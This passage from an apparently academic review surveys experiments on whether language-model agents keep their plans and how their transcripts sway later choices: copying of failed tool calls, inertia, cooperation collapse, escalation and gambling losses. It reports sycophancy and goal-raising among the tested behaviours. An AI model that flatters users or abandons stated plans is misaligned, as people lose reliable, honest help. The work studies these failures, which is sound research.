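
where d is how much worse continuing is. After the failure, d = 5 and the model continues 27% of the time. Before the pilot, d = 2.5 and it plans to continue 38% of the time. With enough runs, the difference of 11 points would be statistically significant, although the model prefers to stop in both cases and by the same standard.

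Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a stricter test, which counts a reversal only when the majority choice changes. Here the model stops more than half the time in both forks, so there is no reversal. They prove that this test doesn't wrongly reject expected utility under a wide range of assumptions about the errors. An earlier survey of 143 studies with people counted 78% as showing the common ratio effect, but under the majority test 41% do.

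The majority test can also be applied to Busemeyer and colleagues' students. At Purdue, they chose the gamble 62% of the time when planning and 67% on arrival. Both are majorities, and the planning rate is closer to one half, as we would expect from random errors. At Indiana, the majority changed, with 56% choosing the gamble when planning and 48% on arrival. The change was clearer at the middle level of punishment, where the rate was 60% when planning but only 45% on arrival. Random errors of this kind can't move a rate across one half.

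The stricter test also misses changes that a company would want to know about. For example, a model passes if it plans to stop 95% of the time and then stops only 55% of the time. The weaker comparison can be valid if the randomness comes from the agent's tastes, so that it draws a slightly different utility function on each run and then follows it exactly. In that case, dividing the chances by four changes nothing, and the two rates should be equal. Nobody knows which account suits language models better, so testers should report both the rates and whether the majority changed. Statistical tests for circular preferences also depend on assumptions about noise.

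### What experiments on language models have measured

No published experiment seems to have asked a language model all three questions, though several recent ones come close.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans for household chores, web browsing and programming tasks, then work through them with an ordinary agent loop. They counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out all its checkable steps in order, even with other actions in between. Agents kept between 12% and 68% of their plans, depending on the model and the kind of task. Agents kept longer plans less often. On household chores, one model kept half of its plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with six or seven.

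Most of this apparently strong evidence of dynamic inconsistency may have another explanation. The plans were lists of steps that didn't cover what to do if a drawer turned out to be empty, so an agent that changes course after finding an empty drawer isn't reversing a decision about empty drawers. It may also have failed to carry out a step. The pilot avoids this problem because the agent is asked in advance about the exact event that later occurs. The study also doesn't include a fresh context, so it can't test separability.

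Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the model could claim a reward of 1 and end the game, or wait, and waiting to the end earned 2. Across 84,540 runs with eight families of models, the model claimed at the first step in 6% of runs and at some point in roughly one in six. Claiming late earns no more than claiming at once, so a model that waits and then claims seems to have abandoned a plan. But the researchers never asked the models what their plans were, and random choice could again explain the late claims. If a model's preferences never changed but it had about a 0.65% chance of claiming at each later step, the total would still reach about one in six.

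Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to separate what a model wants from the other things that influence its choices. Three models played games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner, whose rule they knew. The researchers fitted a utility function that covers the model's own earnings, the partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated five features of how the model turns these values into actions:

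- how much it discounts later rounds
- how often it looks only one step ahead (ω)
- how reliably it picks the better option (β)
- how strongly it tends to repeat its last action (b)
- how often it chooses at random (ε).

With n actions available, the probability of action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full(a) + ω × p_one(a)] + ε/n.

Here p_full comes from planning over all remaining rounds and p_one from looking one step ahead. Each is proportional to e^(βq(a) + bR(a)), where q(a) is the value of action a under that kind of planning, and R(a) is 1 if a repeats the last action and 0 otherwise.

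In the pilot project, the second attempt is the last decision, so looking further ahead can't change the choice after the failure or in the fresh context. Discounting and one-step planning therefore can't explain a difference between those two choices, but repetition can. Suppose a model continues 27% of the time in a fresh context, where it has no earlier action to repeat. If the transcript calls both payments "invest" and b is 1.5, the model continues 62% of the time after the failed pilot. The change in the majority choice passes even Echenique and Tserenjigmid's stricter test, although the model values the options exactly as before. A tester can check for repetition by giving the two payments different names, or by adding a fork in which the last recorded action was to decline something.

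The researchers also gave the models 15 sets of one-off choices about the same values. In these, the models put about as much weight on the partner's earnings as on their own, but in the games they put almost none on the partner's. The gap remained in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan, so poor planning can't fully explain it. The gap isn't clear evidence of a failure of separability either, because the one-off choices differed from the games in much more than what had come before them.

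Fitting preferences and decision habits together predicted new choices better than assuming the model plans perfectly. But Abels and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of preferences and habits can fit the same choices. A small contribution to a shared pot might mean the model cares little about its partner, discounts later rounds or looks only one step ahead. Forks offer another way to tell such explanations apart, because the tester can change one line of the transcript and leave the rest unchanged.

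## Do models choose differently when only the transcript differs?

To find out why a model continues after a failed pilot, a tester can keep the offer the same and change only the record of what came before. Six recent studies do something similar with tool calls, mazes, quiz questions, games and political opinions. In all six, at least some models chose differently when the record changed. It is harder to tell which part of the record caused this.

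A record can affect a choice by giving information about the remaining options, as a failed pilot does when nobody has stated the odds, or by serving as text to imitate. Language models learn by predicting how texts continue, and texts often repeat themselves, so a model is more likely to produce a phrase that has already occurred. The text that an agent continues includes its own earlier actions. An experimenter can separate the two effects by changing either the record's wording or its information while holding the other constant.

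### Repeating a call that has just failed

When a tool call fails, the error message in the transcript should discourage the model from making the same call again. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether it does in six small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

The models worked in a simulated office with twelve tools, on tasks such as looking up a contact or writing a file. Gumaan added fixed errors to correct tool calls, for example by making the tool's name plural or leaving out a required argument. Every model therefore faced the same failed calls, whether or not it would have made those mistakes itself.

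Let C be the transcript before the failed attempt, a the failed call and o_fail the error message. The *corrective gain* is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + (a, o_fail)),

where π gives the probability that the model writes exactly a. If recording the failure makes the model less likely to write the call again, G is positive. It was negative in all six models, with an average of −17.4. The logarithms are natural ones, so each extra 1 multiplies a probability by about 2.7. Averaged over the length of a call, the gain was about −1.03 per token, which means that the record of the failure made each token of the call about 2.8 times as likely.

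Gumaan also compared four candidate calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. On average, the failed call's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

Recording a failure puts the words of the call into the transcript, and it also tells the model that the call didn't work. To separate these effects, Gumaan used another version of the transcript, in which the same call gets a neutral reply, o_neutral, that acknowledges the call without reporting success or failure. Then

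copying = log π(a | C + (a, o_neutral)) − log π(a | C)

meaning = log π(a | C + (a, o_fail)) − log π(a | C + (a, o_neutral)).

Adding the two terms cancels the neutral version and leaves −G. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying contributed 9.9 and meaning 4.0, so the log-probability of the failed call rose by 13.9. Across the six models, copying accounted for 83% of the rise.

| Model | Copying | Meaning | Share of probability, before → after | Exact repeats after failure |
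|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |

The last column shows how often a model would repeat the failed call exactly if the software always picked the most probable token. The average rises from 0% before the failure to 19% after it, almost entirely because of the three SmolLM2 models. Two models never repeated the call exactly, although it had become much more likely for them too.

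If the models had acted on the error message, the meaning term would be large and negative, but in the office tasks it is positive for every model. Gumaan suggests that explaining an error repeats the names of the tool and the argument, which gives the model more to copy. When three of the models repaired faulty Python programs, the meaning term was negative, as it should be, but small. The effect of copying was typically about 61 times as large.

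The failed call became more likely by 17.4 on the same scale and the correct call by 4.3, so the model shifted toward the mistake. Copying could explain both increases, because the correct call often differs from the failed one by a single word.

With two of the models, Gumaan varied how the transcript described the failure. Shortening the error message to a category made no clear difference, nor did adding a hint about how to correct the call or an instruction not to repeat failed calls. The failed call's log-probability rose by another 0.7 when the error message quoted the call, so that it appeared twice, and by 3.3 when the same call failed a second time. Replacing the call and the error with a bare note that attempt 1 had failed lowered the log-probability by 18.6, about as much as the full record had raised it. The note contained less information than the full record, but it left the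 models with no call to copy.

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks by itself. With the ordinary transcript, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. When the software replaced each failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong, the share was 16%, though with so few tasks this fall could be chance. When the software deleted failed attempts, the share rose to 80%, because the software always chose the most probable token and so the model made the same choice when given the same transcript again. Neither change helped the model complete more tasks.

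The record in these experiments did usefully show that the call didn't work. But the models responded mainly to how the record was worded, and their choices shifted in the opposite direction from the one this information supported.

The effect may be weaker in large models. In the office tasks, the largest model copied less than the smallest in each family that Gumaan tested at more than one size. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan therefore rejects the estimate as a prediction. Nobody has measured the corrective gain in the strongest models.

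### Long and short histories of the same state

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found signs of similar copying in somewhat larger models over longer runs. They compared three ways of handling an agent's history in eight environments, including household chores, online shopping, mazes and word games. The first kept the whole history, and the second kept only the last six rounds. The third, called clipping, let the history grow to twelve rounds, cut it back to the latest round, and repeated the cycle.

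| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Clipped history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

Averaged over the eight environments, all three models scored lowest with the full history. A full history contains everything a shorter one does, so an agent that used it well would score at least as high.

The older history helped in some cases, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on household chores with its full history and 52.5 with only the last six rounds, and it also did best at shopping with the full history. The much newer GPT-5.6 Luna also did worse in Chittepu and colleagues' tests when it saw only recent turns. All three models in the table are small or old, so their scores are weak evidence that a current agent would benefit from seeing less of its history.

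To see how the length of a history affects a single choice, Wan and colleagues had a model act twice from the same state, once with its full history and once with only the recent part. They kept the pairs in which the two actions differed and trained the model to prefer the action it had chosen with the short history, without using any information about which action worked better. Some pairs would have differed even with identical transcripts, because the software draws actions at random. But training on random differences alone should not have helped, and Qwen3-8B's average rose from 68.9 to 72.5 with clipping and from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history. Llama-3.1-8B hardly improved, so the evidence that long histories lead to worse choices in the same state comes mainly from one model.

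In a maze experiment, every run began from the same position with the same goal, but the transcript contained one of two invented histories of equal length. In one, the agent had made direct progress by moving left, left, up and up. In the other, it had moved right, left, right and left. Agents given the second history did much worse over the next 60 steps, although the earlier moves gave them no reason to keep moving from side to side.

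Keeping only the last six rounds didn't solve the problem. The four invented moves soon dropped out of the transcript, but by then the agent had made similar moves of its own, and it copied those instead. Agents with this window scored 3.1 after the bad start, while those with clipped histories scored 32.8.

Wan and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes each new token. When a model wrote the tenth token of a reply, for example, it drew unusually heavily on text around the tenth token of its earlier replies. This is consistent with the model copying its earlier replies in order, but the researchers do not claim that it proves what caused the poor scores.

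### Do similar answers come in runs because of the history?

A model can also repeat a kind of behaviour without repeating any exact words. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied three: giving wrong answers to quiz questions, refusing harmful requests, and sycophancy, or going along with the user. For each, they calculated

S = P(present after present) + P(absent after absent).

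The second term equals 1 − P(present after absent), so S − 1 is the probability of the behaviour after a turn that included it minus its probability after a turn that didn't. If the previous turn makes no difference, S is 1. Across three models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, S averaged 1.31, a difference of 31 percentage points. It was highest for refusals, at almost 1.6, and lowest for wrong answers, at just over 1.1.

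Much of this difference may come from the order of the questions rather than from the record. The researchers put similar questions one after another. A model that knows little about medieval France will get several questions about it wrong in a row, even if it can't see its earlier answers. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the runs largely disappeared. They take this to mean that history affects a model only in a coherent conversation, but shuffling would also break up the runs if similar questions had caused them.

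A better test keeps the current question the same and compares conversations where the previous answer showed the behaviour with conversations where it didn't. Simhi and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, and their figures imply differences of 3 to 20 points, depending on the dataset. The earlier answer therefore still seems to have some effect, but a smaller one than the first estimate suggests.

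They also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, on quiz questions and sycophancy. Most values of S were close to 1. The exceptions were 1.23 for GPT-5 and 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5, both in conversations where the user suggested the correct answer. The researchers didn't repeat the fixed-question test on these models, so the runs could again come from similar questions.

Whether the earlier transcript carried information relevant to the next choice depends on the behaviour. Getting one quiz question wrong is no reason to get the next one wrong. But a series of dangerous requests can be a good reason for caution about another, whether or not the model refused them.

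### A record that models counted instead of copying

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, a model has to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise, with no opponent or prize. It makes ten choices in a row, and in one version of the experiment each prompt lists the model's earlier choices. The prompt also states that the same probabilities apply to every decision, so each choice should be an independent draw and the list should not affect it.

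The six models include Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are among the newest in any of the six studies. When the two letters were supposed to be equally likely, the list brought five of the models to within about five percentage points of an even split. Gemma 4, for example, went from choosing the first letter named in the instruction 74% of the time to 50%.

These five models reached that result by alternating. They switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so one choice usually predicted the next. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas fair coin tosses would do that in about 12 of 48. When one letter was supposed to have a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of its 48 sequences. The sixth model, Nemotron 3.5, alternated much less and still favoured one letter.

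Alternating like this is nearly the opposite of copying. In the formula that Abels and colleagues fitted to models' choices in games, it would appear as a negative tendency to repeat the last action, so a tester who looked only for repetition would miss it.

The alternation would make sense if the goal were for the ten choices together to match the stated proportions. The count so far would then matter, as the running total does for a controller that has to reach 100. But the prompt specified a probability for each individual choice, so the models may have used the past correctly for a different goal.

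The list had much less effect on the three commercial models when the two probabilities were unequal. They chose the more likely letter almost every time with or without it. In 960 decisions with the list, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the less likely letter 5 times; it would have done so about 166 times if it had followed the instructions. A record can therefore strongly affect a model's choices in one version of a task and barely affect them in another.

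### When the past is evidence

In repeated games, a player has good reason to look at the past, because the other player's past moves help predict their next one. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had groups of two or three copies of the same model play for up to 500 rounds. They used four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. The researchers varied how many earlier rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

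When shown no history, most models rarely cooperated in most of the games. Showing them a couple of rounds usually raised cooperation, but in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when shown two rounds and 21% of the time when shown 80. In the other 10 combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, cooperated essentially every time in the prisoner's dilemma when shown any history.

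To test whether the length or the content of the history caused the collapse in cooperation, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested, then fell again as more of the real rounds were restored. So the content of the history mattered, and its length alone couldn't explain the collapse.

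This experiment doesn't separate the effect of information from the effect of imitation. The invented rounds showed a partner who always cooperated, which is a good reason to cooperate, but they also showed the model cooperating, which gave it something to copy. A clearer experiment would change only the model's recorded moves and leave the partner's alone. Even that wouldn't separate the two perfectly, because a partner who remembers being cheated may retaliate, so the model's past moves can also be relevant to its next choice.

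Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it answered directly and only 7% of the time when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues found that models often used their reasoning to list past defections, which puts more text about defection in front of the model just before it chooses. But removing the reasoning didn't help every model. In the same game, Gemma-3-12B earned an average of 4.1 per round without reasoning and 6.3 with it, when full cooperation would have earned 10. (These averages give earlier rounds more weight.)

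The study used open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The larger ones weren't always more robust. With 80 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma but only 7% of the time in the trust game.

A model can also have good reason to change its answer when the transcript contains an argument. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked the question again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 55% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 25%. GPT-5 changed its position in 73% of cases when another model tried to persuade it with relevant facts.

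Reading had smaller effects than the debates. The models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When GPT-5 did its own research on the same kinds of material, it changed only 1.7% of its stated positions, so random variation can explain little of GPT-5's change after reading. There is no similar comparison for the debates, which used different questions.

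Geng and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to specific information. For each survey topic, they removed the sentences most closely related to it and asked again. After reading conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 87% of cases with 10 sentences removed and in 90% with 200 removed. These rates are higher than the 27% above because they come from a smaller set of texts and topics. The researchers conclude that the overall framing of the texts mattered more than information about the topic.

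The evidence for this is weak. Removing 200 sentences from a book can leave most of its argument in place, and Grok 4 also changed its answer in 90% of cases when it read only the 50 most closely related sentences. Either part of the text was enough to change the answer. A reader persuaded by an author's general principles might reasonably change their mind on gun control without reading anything about guns, but a model that continues the author's politics as a style would give the same answers. These results, from 2025 models, don't show which of the two the models were doing.

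### A decision state that tracks nothing of value

The exact words of a failed call affect what Gumaan's small models do next, so those words are part of the models' decision state. If the payoff is finishing the task, the words aren't part of the payoff-relevant state, because rewording the failure doesn't change the agent's options or its chances of success. The transcript can therefore be the agent's whole decision state even when its effect on the agent's choices is unrelated to the value of the options.

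Machina's case for counting past risks and Broome's test for telling outcomes apart can help defend history-dependent choice, but neither justifies choosing differently because a phrase happens to appear twice in a log. If a model's choice changes with the wording alone, we have no reason to think it values anything about its past.

Copying could also make an agent break its plans. Suppose an agent plans to try a different tool if its first call fails. When it makes this plan, the call isn't yet in the transcript, so there is nothing to copy. After the failure, the call is there, and the agent is much more likely to repeat it. It may then break its plan even though it foresaw the failure and nothing it cares about has changed. None of the six studies asked agents for such a plan. Testers who do should try both quoting the exact call and only describing it, because quoting it might affect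 the plan too.

Gumaan's method could be adapted to the pilot project. Suppose a model continues in 27% of runs in a fresh context, in 50% when the transcript records its first "invest" with a neutral reply, and in 62% when the transcript also reports the failure. In log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), these rates are about −1.0, 0 and 0.5. The recorded investment would account for two thirds of the rise in log-odds and the reported failure for the other third.

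The first part could still reflect a concern about the payment of 80 as well as copying. To tell them apart, the tester can report the payment without the word "invest". If the rate drops back to 27%, the model was copying the word. If it stays at 50%, the model is responding to the payment itself, as people do when they keep funding a losing project because of what they have already spent.

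## Do models throw good money after bad or chase losses?

People sometimes keep paying for a failing project because of what they have already paid, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Gamblers do something similar when they raise their stakes to win back their losses. Researchers have tested language models for both habits with business cases, search tasks, slot machines and stock orders.

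Models lost money in several of these experiments, but losses alone don't show that their choices depended on their history. An agent that always bets 20 dollars on an unfavourable machine will probably go broke, although past results never affect its choice. There can also be good reasons to take the past into account, for instance when earlier results are evidence about later ones.

### Reading about an earlier investment

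In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) repeated a classic 1970s experiment with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The model played a finance executive who gave $10 million of research money to one of two divisions, learned how that division did over the next five years, and then split another $20 million between the two. In half of the runs, a predecessor had made the first choice. In the original experiment, people were most likely to put more money into a division if they had chosen it themselves and it had then done badly.

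| Who made the first choice | How the division did | Average amount it received next, out of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Badly | 4.65 million |
| A predecessor | Badly | 5.18 million |
| The model | Well | 14.41 million |
| A predecessor | Well | 14.19 million |

The past strongly affected these choices, but mainly as evidence, since a division that has done badly for five years is likely to be a worse investment. Only the difference between the first two rows could show commitment. The model gave slightly less to a failed division it had chosen itself than to one its predecessor had chosen, which is the reverse of escalation. This difference is hard to interpret because the researchers picked the predecessor's division at random but let the model pick its own. They also told the model that its job was at stake only when it had made the first choice.

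The model also acted as an adviser to an executive who wanted to put more money into the same division. It supported none of 500 such plans after the division had done badly, but only 5.6% after the division had done well, so the low support may have been a response to the plan itself rather than to the division's past results.

Neither experiment included runs with no earlier investment, so they can't show whether the first 10 million mattered. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, made that comparison with gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model read about a project with or without a sentence on earlier spending, and Bose measured how much the sentence raised the rate of continuing. Bose also varied whether the prompt named the psychological effect being tested, whether the case came from a textbook or was invented, and which personality the prompt assigned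 to the model. This gave 12 conditions with 160 responses each. The effect was zero in nine conditions and at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three, compared with about 35 points in people.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the descriptions also state that continuing has poor prospects and that abandoning the project is more cost-effective. A model that accepts this will stop whether or not it reads about earlier spending, so the sentence about that spending can hardly change its decision. A stronger test would use terms on which the model was nearly undecided. Still, Bose cites earlier tests of eight models that found weak or negligible effects, so the case for a small effect doesn't rest on one model.

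The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Neither found escalation when a single model read about an ordinary past investment and decided for itself what to do next. Barkett and colleagues found it only when they added a group discussion or a detailed persona.

### Group discussion and a personal stake

In the discussion experiment, two copies of o4-mini exchanged three rounds of messages after the first investment had failed. When one copy made the decision and the other advised it, they escalated in 46.2% of 249 runs. When they decided as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of 251 runs.

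A discussion gives each copy more text in favour of a division and a second copy that seems to agree, but the published averages are inconsistent. The consumer division's average share of the money is 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, exactly the same as the escalation rates. Those two figures would give an overall average of about 0.73, but the reported average is 0.487. There were again no runs without an earlier investment, so the copies may have agreed on a division for reasons unrelated to that investment.

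In the persona experiment, the model played a finance chief who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. It gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in 97% of runs. The researchers count this as strong escalation. However, the character also owned stock options tied to the division, had a reputation that depended on it, and was paying for a divorce and a child's college tuition.

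The options and the reputation affect the character's future, so they are part of its payoff-relevant state. The character may therefore be helping the division out of self-interest rather than because of sunk costs. A shareholder would call this a conflict of interest. To find out whether the twenty years mattered, a tester could keep the options and describe the character as newly hired.

### A past made of actions

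These studies described the past in prose. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) instead presented it as an agent's transcript does, as a series of actions and results. The agents answered questions by searching small collections of invented documents, some of which led towards the answer and others to a dead end. Xiao and Yu wrote ten earlier steps into each agent's history, either failed searches along the dead end or neutral steps of the same form and length. Either way, the agent had 12 tool calls left.

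After the neutral history, eight of the nine models switched to a productive line of search in every run. The dead-end history made switching less common in most models:

| Model | Fall in switching, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 |
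| GLM-5 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 |

These choices were history-dependent, and the history was payoff-relevant, but it favoured the opposite choice. Ten failed searches are a reason to try something else, yet the models were less likely to do so than after a history without that evidence.

Xiao and Yu also described identical work as either the agent's own or someone else's, and found no detectable difference in switching. Responsibility for the failure therefore seems to have mattered little, and the agents' persistence doesn't show that they felt bound by their earlier work. They could have persisted because they were copying earlier actions, or because the transcript was full of search terms from the dead end.

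A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, could not take this test because its safety system filters out invented tool histories. Experimenters may find it harder to use such histories with newer models.

Persistence can also be sensible because past work has left less to do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) accounts for this in a game where players fill fishing nets by collecting three kinds of sea animal. Players must decide whether to abandon a partly filled net when better offers arrive for another. The researchers calculated how much a player would gain by abandoning a net, given what was already in it. They then estimated how large this gain had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to persist.

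People often stick with goals they would do better to abandon. At least one model behaved much as people do in this game, although the researchers couldn't rule out that it had seen the published human data in training. Centaur, a model trained to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments, had the opposite bias and switched goals more often than the task required. Each model played only 40 games, but the calculation accounts for past progress, so it measures excessive persistence better than the business cases do.

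Agents can also persist with a choice when they have spent nothing on it. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times which of two other agents should do a task. In most runs they settled on one within a few rounds and kept choosing it, even when it was the worse of the two. The early results were some evidence about the two agents, but too little to justify never trying the other one again.

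The format in which a model sees past rounds can affect its choices even when the content is the same. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had models choose 100 times between two options whose payoffs they had to learn. In one task, option B paid 8 whenever option A paid 6, and otherwise both paid nothing. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose B 96% of the time when each prompt included a summary of all earlier rounds, but 67% when the rounds appeared only as earlier turns of the conversation. For GPT-4o mini, the rates were 77% and 59%. Both models are old, but the result suggests that a model that ignores sunk costs in a one-paragraph story may not ignore them in a long transcript.

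### Going broke at a slot machine

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models 100 dollars and a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so a bet lost 10% of its value on average. Each round's prompt listed the balance and earlier results, and the model could bet or stop. In half of the games every bet was 10 dollars, and in the other half the model chose a stake from 5 to 100 dollars each round.

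| Model | Bankrupt with fixed bets | Bankrupt with chosen bets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |

The researchers looked for loss chasing by measuring how much the stake, as a share of the balance, rose from one round to the next, counting any fall as zero. When models chose their own stakes, the average rise was 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. With fixed bets, it was 10% after a loss.

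The measure can rise even when a model isn't chasing losses. A model that always bets 20 dollars stakes 20% of its 100-dollar balance at first and 25% after one loss, when it has 80 dollars left. That counts as a rise of 25%, although the bet hasn't changed. After a win the share falls, which counts as zero. Random variation also adds to the score. A model that tossed a coin each round to decide whether to bet 10% or 20% of its balance would score 25% on average after both wins and losses. Lee and colleagues recognise the first problem and describe the measure as exposure to risk, not as proof that models raise their bets.

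A direct test would compare games in which the model reached the same balance in different ways. If it bets more with 70 dollars after falling from 100 than after climbing from 40, its bets depend on how it reached that balance. Bankruptcy rates can't show whether this is happening, because a model whose bets depend only on its current balance can also go bankrupt.

Lee and colleagues tried to find the cause by changing the betting rules for Llama-3.1-8B. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games with a fixed $70 bet, in 5% when it chose one bet of up to $70 and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose a new bet every round. In those last games it bet only $31 on average, but it played about 16 rounds, compared with one round with the fixed bet.

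The researchers conclude that the harm comes from choosing again after a loss. That seems right about where the money is lost, but it doesn't show that the model was trying to recover its losses. After a first loss of 70 dollars, the fixed rule let the model either stop or bet the remaining 30, while the free rule also let it bet a much smaller amount. It may have continued under the free rule because a smaller bet was a more attractive option, not because the loss had more influence on its choice.

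Past results were also useful evidence in many of the games, because some prompts didn't give the odds and some suggested that the machine might follow a hidden pattern. But even when the prompt gave both the chance of winning and the payout, Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 79% of the games where it chose its own bets, and GPT-4o-mini did in 25%.

A more explicit instruction helped. In a separate experiment with bets of up to 70 dollars, the researchers told the models that the game lost money on average and that stopping immediately would maximise expected value. When the models chose their bet sizes, this instruction reduced Llama's bankruptcy rate from 82% to 47% and Gemini's from 32% to 2%. At least part of the problem seems to have been a failure to work out or apply the right standard, rather than attachment to the lost money.

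### When a target makes losses matter

Lee and colleagues also tested an investment game with a safe exit and three gambles. The gambles offered a 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, or a 10% chance of 9 times, so each lost 10% of the stake on average. Asking the models to set themselves a goal raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to about 36% and made them choose the riskiest gamble more often.

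A goal can make this sensible, as it did for the controller that had to reach a total of 100. Suppose an agent has one round left and needs to finish with at least 100 dollars. Its best gamble depends on how much it has:

| Balance | Best gamble | Chance of reaching 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake | 50% |
| 50 | 25% chance of 3.6 times the stake | 25% |
| 20 | 10% chance of 9 times the stake | 10% |

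With 60 dollars the agent can reach the target through the safest gamble, but with 50 it can't, because betting all its money on that gamble and winning would bring only 90. It should therefore take greater risks as it loses money. The balance is payoff-relevant, as the controller's running total was, but how the agent came to have 50 dollars is not, so this differs from loss chasing even though it looks similar.

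This defence works only if the target stays fixed. Models told to set a goal went on to raise it in about 25% to 37% of games, counting only goals they stated outright. The terms of the gambles were in the prompt throughout, so the models had learned nothing new about them. This result comes closer to a broken plan than any other result on gambling. But a target isn't quite a plan, because nobody had asked the model whether the software should end the game once the model reached its target. The test that separates plan-breaking from history-dependence needs that answer.

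### Losses on paper and losses already settled

People respond differently to a loss depending on whether they regard it as final. Economists call this the realization effect. Someone whose investment has fallen in value tends to take more risk while they still hold it, and less after they have closed the account and the money has changed hands.

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) collected 54,450 responses from several models to short gambling stories. The stories varied the size of an earlier gain or loss and whether it was realized or still on paper. The model then chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs for its next session and a level of risk from 1 to 5.

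The stories affected the choices, but not in the way they usually affect people's. Wagers rose after large paper losses and fell after small ones. They also rose after larger realized losses, whereas people become more cautious after such losses. A change in wealth could be payoff-relevant, but it doesn't readily explain the increase, because having less money is usually a reason to bet less.

The evidence that the size of a past loss matters is clearer than the evidence that it matters whether the loss was realized. Walsh and Barkett compared paper outcomes with breaking even on paper, but compared realized outcomes with a small realized loss. Isolating the effect of realizing a loss would require comparing a paper loss with a realized loss of the same size.

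They also found a pattern in the internal activity of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, that distinguished paper outcomes from realized ones, including in stories they hadn't used to find it. If this pattern controlled the choice, strengthening it should have shifted the wagers in one direction and reversing it should have shifted them in the other. Neither did so reliably, and the median change was zero at every strength they tried. A model's internal activity can therefore reflect a fact in its transcript without that fact clearly affecting its choice. Treating the whole transcript as the decision state limits what a choice can depend on, but many details in the transcript may have no effect.

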